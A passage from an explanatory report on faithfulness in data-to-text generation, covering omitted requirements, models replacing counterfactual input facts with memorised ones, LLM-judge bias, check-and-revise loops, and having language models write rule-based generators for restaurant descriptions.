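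Models can also miss some of the requirements in a request. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) tested models on questions and writing tasks with several requirements. When asked for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, for instance, GPT-4o named Magellan, who was born in Portugal. The researchers had a language model split each request into its requirements, weight them by importance and check the answer against each one. Even the best models they tested often missed at least one requirement, and failures became more common as requests grew more complex.

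This is only indirect evidence about restaurant texts, because a condition limits which answers are acceptable, while a slot supplies a fact to mention. A model may find it easier to mention seven facts than to satisfy seven conditions at once. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the default judge. A direct test would give current models inputs with 10, 50 and 200 required facts and count the omissions.

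### Do models overwrite facts that contradict their training?

When a language model's input contains a false statement, the model may write what it learned in training instead. In one case from Kochelka and colleagues, the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date, although it was prompted to use only the triples and keep every value. This is the same kind of substitution as writing "Italian" when the input has "French", except that the substituted value is true.

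Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, devised a way to measure this. They took graphs of true facts and made two altered versions of each:

- **Counterfactual.** Other real entities of the same type replace the original ones. In one example, a person born in 1975 takes part in a sporting event in 1970.
- **Fictional.** Invented names replace the real ones, so the model can't have learned anything about them.

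If a model relies on what it has memorised, it should do worst on the counterfactual version. The fictional version is a control because it is unfamiliar but does not contradict anything the model has learned.

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition with this design. Its inputs had two to seven triples, and people rated on a seven-point scale whether each text contained all the information. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much each system's rating fell from true inputs to the other two versions combined. The drop was small except for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, whose rating fell by about 0.39 points. It was 0.15 for a system using Mixtral-8x7B, 0.07 or 0.08 for two systems based on Mistral-7B, and about 0.05 for a rule-based system with no language model. The rule-based system has no memorised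 facts, so strange inputs must lower ratings slightly for other reasons, perhaps because people find the texts harder to check.

Kochelka and colleagues found almost no effect from counterfactual inputs, though they had expected a clear one. On a scale from 1 to 5, counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 points lower than true ones, and fictional inputs scored 0.030 points lower. More than half of the loss therefore also occurs with fictional inputs, which give the model nothing to correct. If each additional error lowers a text's score by one point, a loss of 0.049 means one more faulty text in about 20. For the large models, the loss was only about 0.02 points.

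The measured effect also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek as the judge, it was 0.177 points. That would have looked like good evidence that models correct their input, especially as 81% of DeepSeek's scores on the larger human-rated sample were within one point of the human scores. When the researchers told DeepSeek which inputs were true, false or fictional, its scores rose by 0.148 points on average and agreed less well with the human scores. The same information barely changed Kimi K3's scores.

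Kimi K3 judged texts more leniently when their inputs were true than when they were counterfactual, and this bias was about four times the effect the model measured. If the same bias applied to the whole dataset, human raters would have found no loss for counterfactual inputs and perhaps even a slight gain. However, the researchers chose the human-rated texts to include many difficult cases, so the bias may be smaller for ordinary texts.

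The effect may also have looked small because of the facts used. The researchers chose local Czech and Slovak facts because models are less likely to have memorised them, but a model can't restore the true date if it never learned it. When asked whether an input was true, counterfactual or fictional, the small models did about as well as chance and the best model was right 54% of the time. The effect could be larger for famous facts. In the tests of context-aware decoding, LLaMA-30B with ordinary decoding rarely gave the altered passage's answer. However, those questions each required a single fact, while data-to-text generation requires the model to restate everything it receives.

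Another test measured whether models describe an input less faithfully when they recognise it as false. Medium-sized models scored slightly higher on inputs they had labelled counterfactual than on those they had labelled true. Small models as a group scored lower on the inputs they had labelled counterfactual, but two of the three individually scored higher. Recognising that a fact is false seems to be largely separate from replacing it.

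The conflict should be rare in a restaurant system, because a model has probably memorised nothing about a place like Cotto. The risk is greater for a well-known restaurant that has moved or changed its prices since the model was trained.

### What a developer can still control

Many decoding methods need access to the model's internals. SEA-GUIDE reads attention weights, while critics and context-aware decoding change the probability of each next word. Many commercial interfaces hide the attention weights and most or all of the probabilities. With GPT-3.5, Kasner and Dušek could set the temperature and random seed but could not see some other decoding settings.

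Developers who need full access can run an open-weight model. In the comparison by Kochelka and colleagues, this would not have reduced faithfulness, since gpt-oss-120b scored at least as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Other developers are limited to methods that work on the prompt or on finished texts.

Stricter instructions alone achieve little. Kochelka and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct it. The average score fell by 0.012 points, and nearly half of the outputs did not change. Gemma 4 E2B gained 0.12 points, but Llama 4 Scout, the model that had corrected the battle's date, lost 0.19.

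An example in the prompt can cause models to add information that is not in the input. When Kasner and Dušek included a sample text without the data it described, the models used names from the sample in their own texts.

A reranker with its own checker needs only finished texts, so a system can request several and pick the one with the fewest errors. Kasner and Dušek found that sampled texts were about as good as those from deterministic decoding, so sampling the candidates need not lower their average quality.

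The developer can decide the order and grouping of the facts in advance and give the model a plan or partial draft to work from. Several systems in the GEM competition combined hand-written rules with a language model in roughly this way. The table shows their human ratings out of 7, first for the kind of data used in the WebNLG dataset, then for newly collected data. Each rating is an average across true, counterfactual and fictional inputs.

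| System | Nothing omitted | Nothing added | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, then Mixtral-8x7B with retrieval | 5.75 / 6.03 | 5.50 / 5.81 | 5.96 / 6.12 |
| Rules, then Mistral-7B in two stages | 5.48 / 5.69 | 5.48 / 5.72 | 5.83 / 5.87 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 5.44 / 5.42 | 5.38 / 5.24 | 5.88 / 5.71 |
| Rules only | 5.72 / 5.42 | 5.47 / 5.00 | 4.69 / 4.18 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 4.77 / 4.69 | 4.64 / 4.49 | 5.21 / 5.09 |
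| Rules, then a T5 model with 0.2 billion parameters | 4.59 / 4.34 | 4.50 / 4.12 | 5.30 / 4.89 |

On the new data, the two systems that combine rules with a larger language model omitted and added the least. But the system in the last row also starts with rules and did worst, so the size of the language model matters too. The systems differ in so many ways that we can't isolate the effect of the rules from this table.

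**Checking and revising.** Instead of choosing among texts, a system can tell the model what is wrong and ask for a new version. For Cotto, this could work as follows:

1. The model writes a text.
2. A slot matcher or a second model compares the text with the MR and reports that the price is missing.
3. The model receives the MR, its text and this report, and writes a revised text.
4. The system checks the new text and repeats the process until it finds no errors or reaches a limit.

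*ASPIRO* (2023) describes a version of this loop in which parsing errors trigger the new prompt. A program can detect these errors reliably, but a text with the right form can still give the wrong area. *XQDT*, which also prompts the model to question the checker's report, covers content errors too.

The benefit of checking and revising depends on how often the first text is wrong. Suppose a checker finds every omission but also wrongly flags 2% of complete texts. Suppose also that every needed revision succeeds and a tenth of the unnecessary ones introduce an error. A small model that omits something from 80 of 1,000 texts would then end up with about 2 faulty texts. A large model that starts with 5 would also end up with about 2, after about four unnecessary revisions for every useful one. With a model this reliable, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every error.

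### Having a model write the rules

The rules-only system in the GEM competition was among the best at including every fact from familiar data, but it had the worst grammar. Its accuracy fell on the new data, perhaps because its rules did not cover some of the new relations well. The handcrafted rules in Wen and colleagues' experiments also produced accurate but stiff text, and writing such rules takes work.

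*Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, a 2025 paper, suggests having a language model write the rules. The resulting program then turns data into text without the model.

For restaurants, such a program might have a phrase for each value of each slot and rules for joining the phrases into sentences. A developer can read all the phrases and check whether the one for riverside mentions the city centre. If no phrase is about families, the program can't describe Cotto as family-friendly.

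Omissions are also easier to rule out with Cotto. Its seven slots have 127 non-empty combinations, so a developer can run the program on all of them and check that each text contains the right phrases. No comparable test exists for a prompted model, which may treat two similar inputs differently.

The program can still contain mistakes. If the language model writes a wrong phrase for a low rating and nobody notices, every badly rated restaurant gets the wrong description, though the developer has to correct the phrase only once. The method also suits some data better than others. Restaurant data has few slots, most with short lists of values, whereas a weather forecast needs rules for choosing which of hundreds of measurements to mention. Those rules are harder to write and check, whether a person or a language model writes them.
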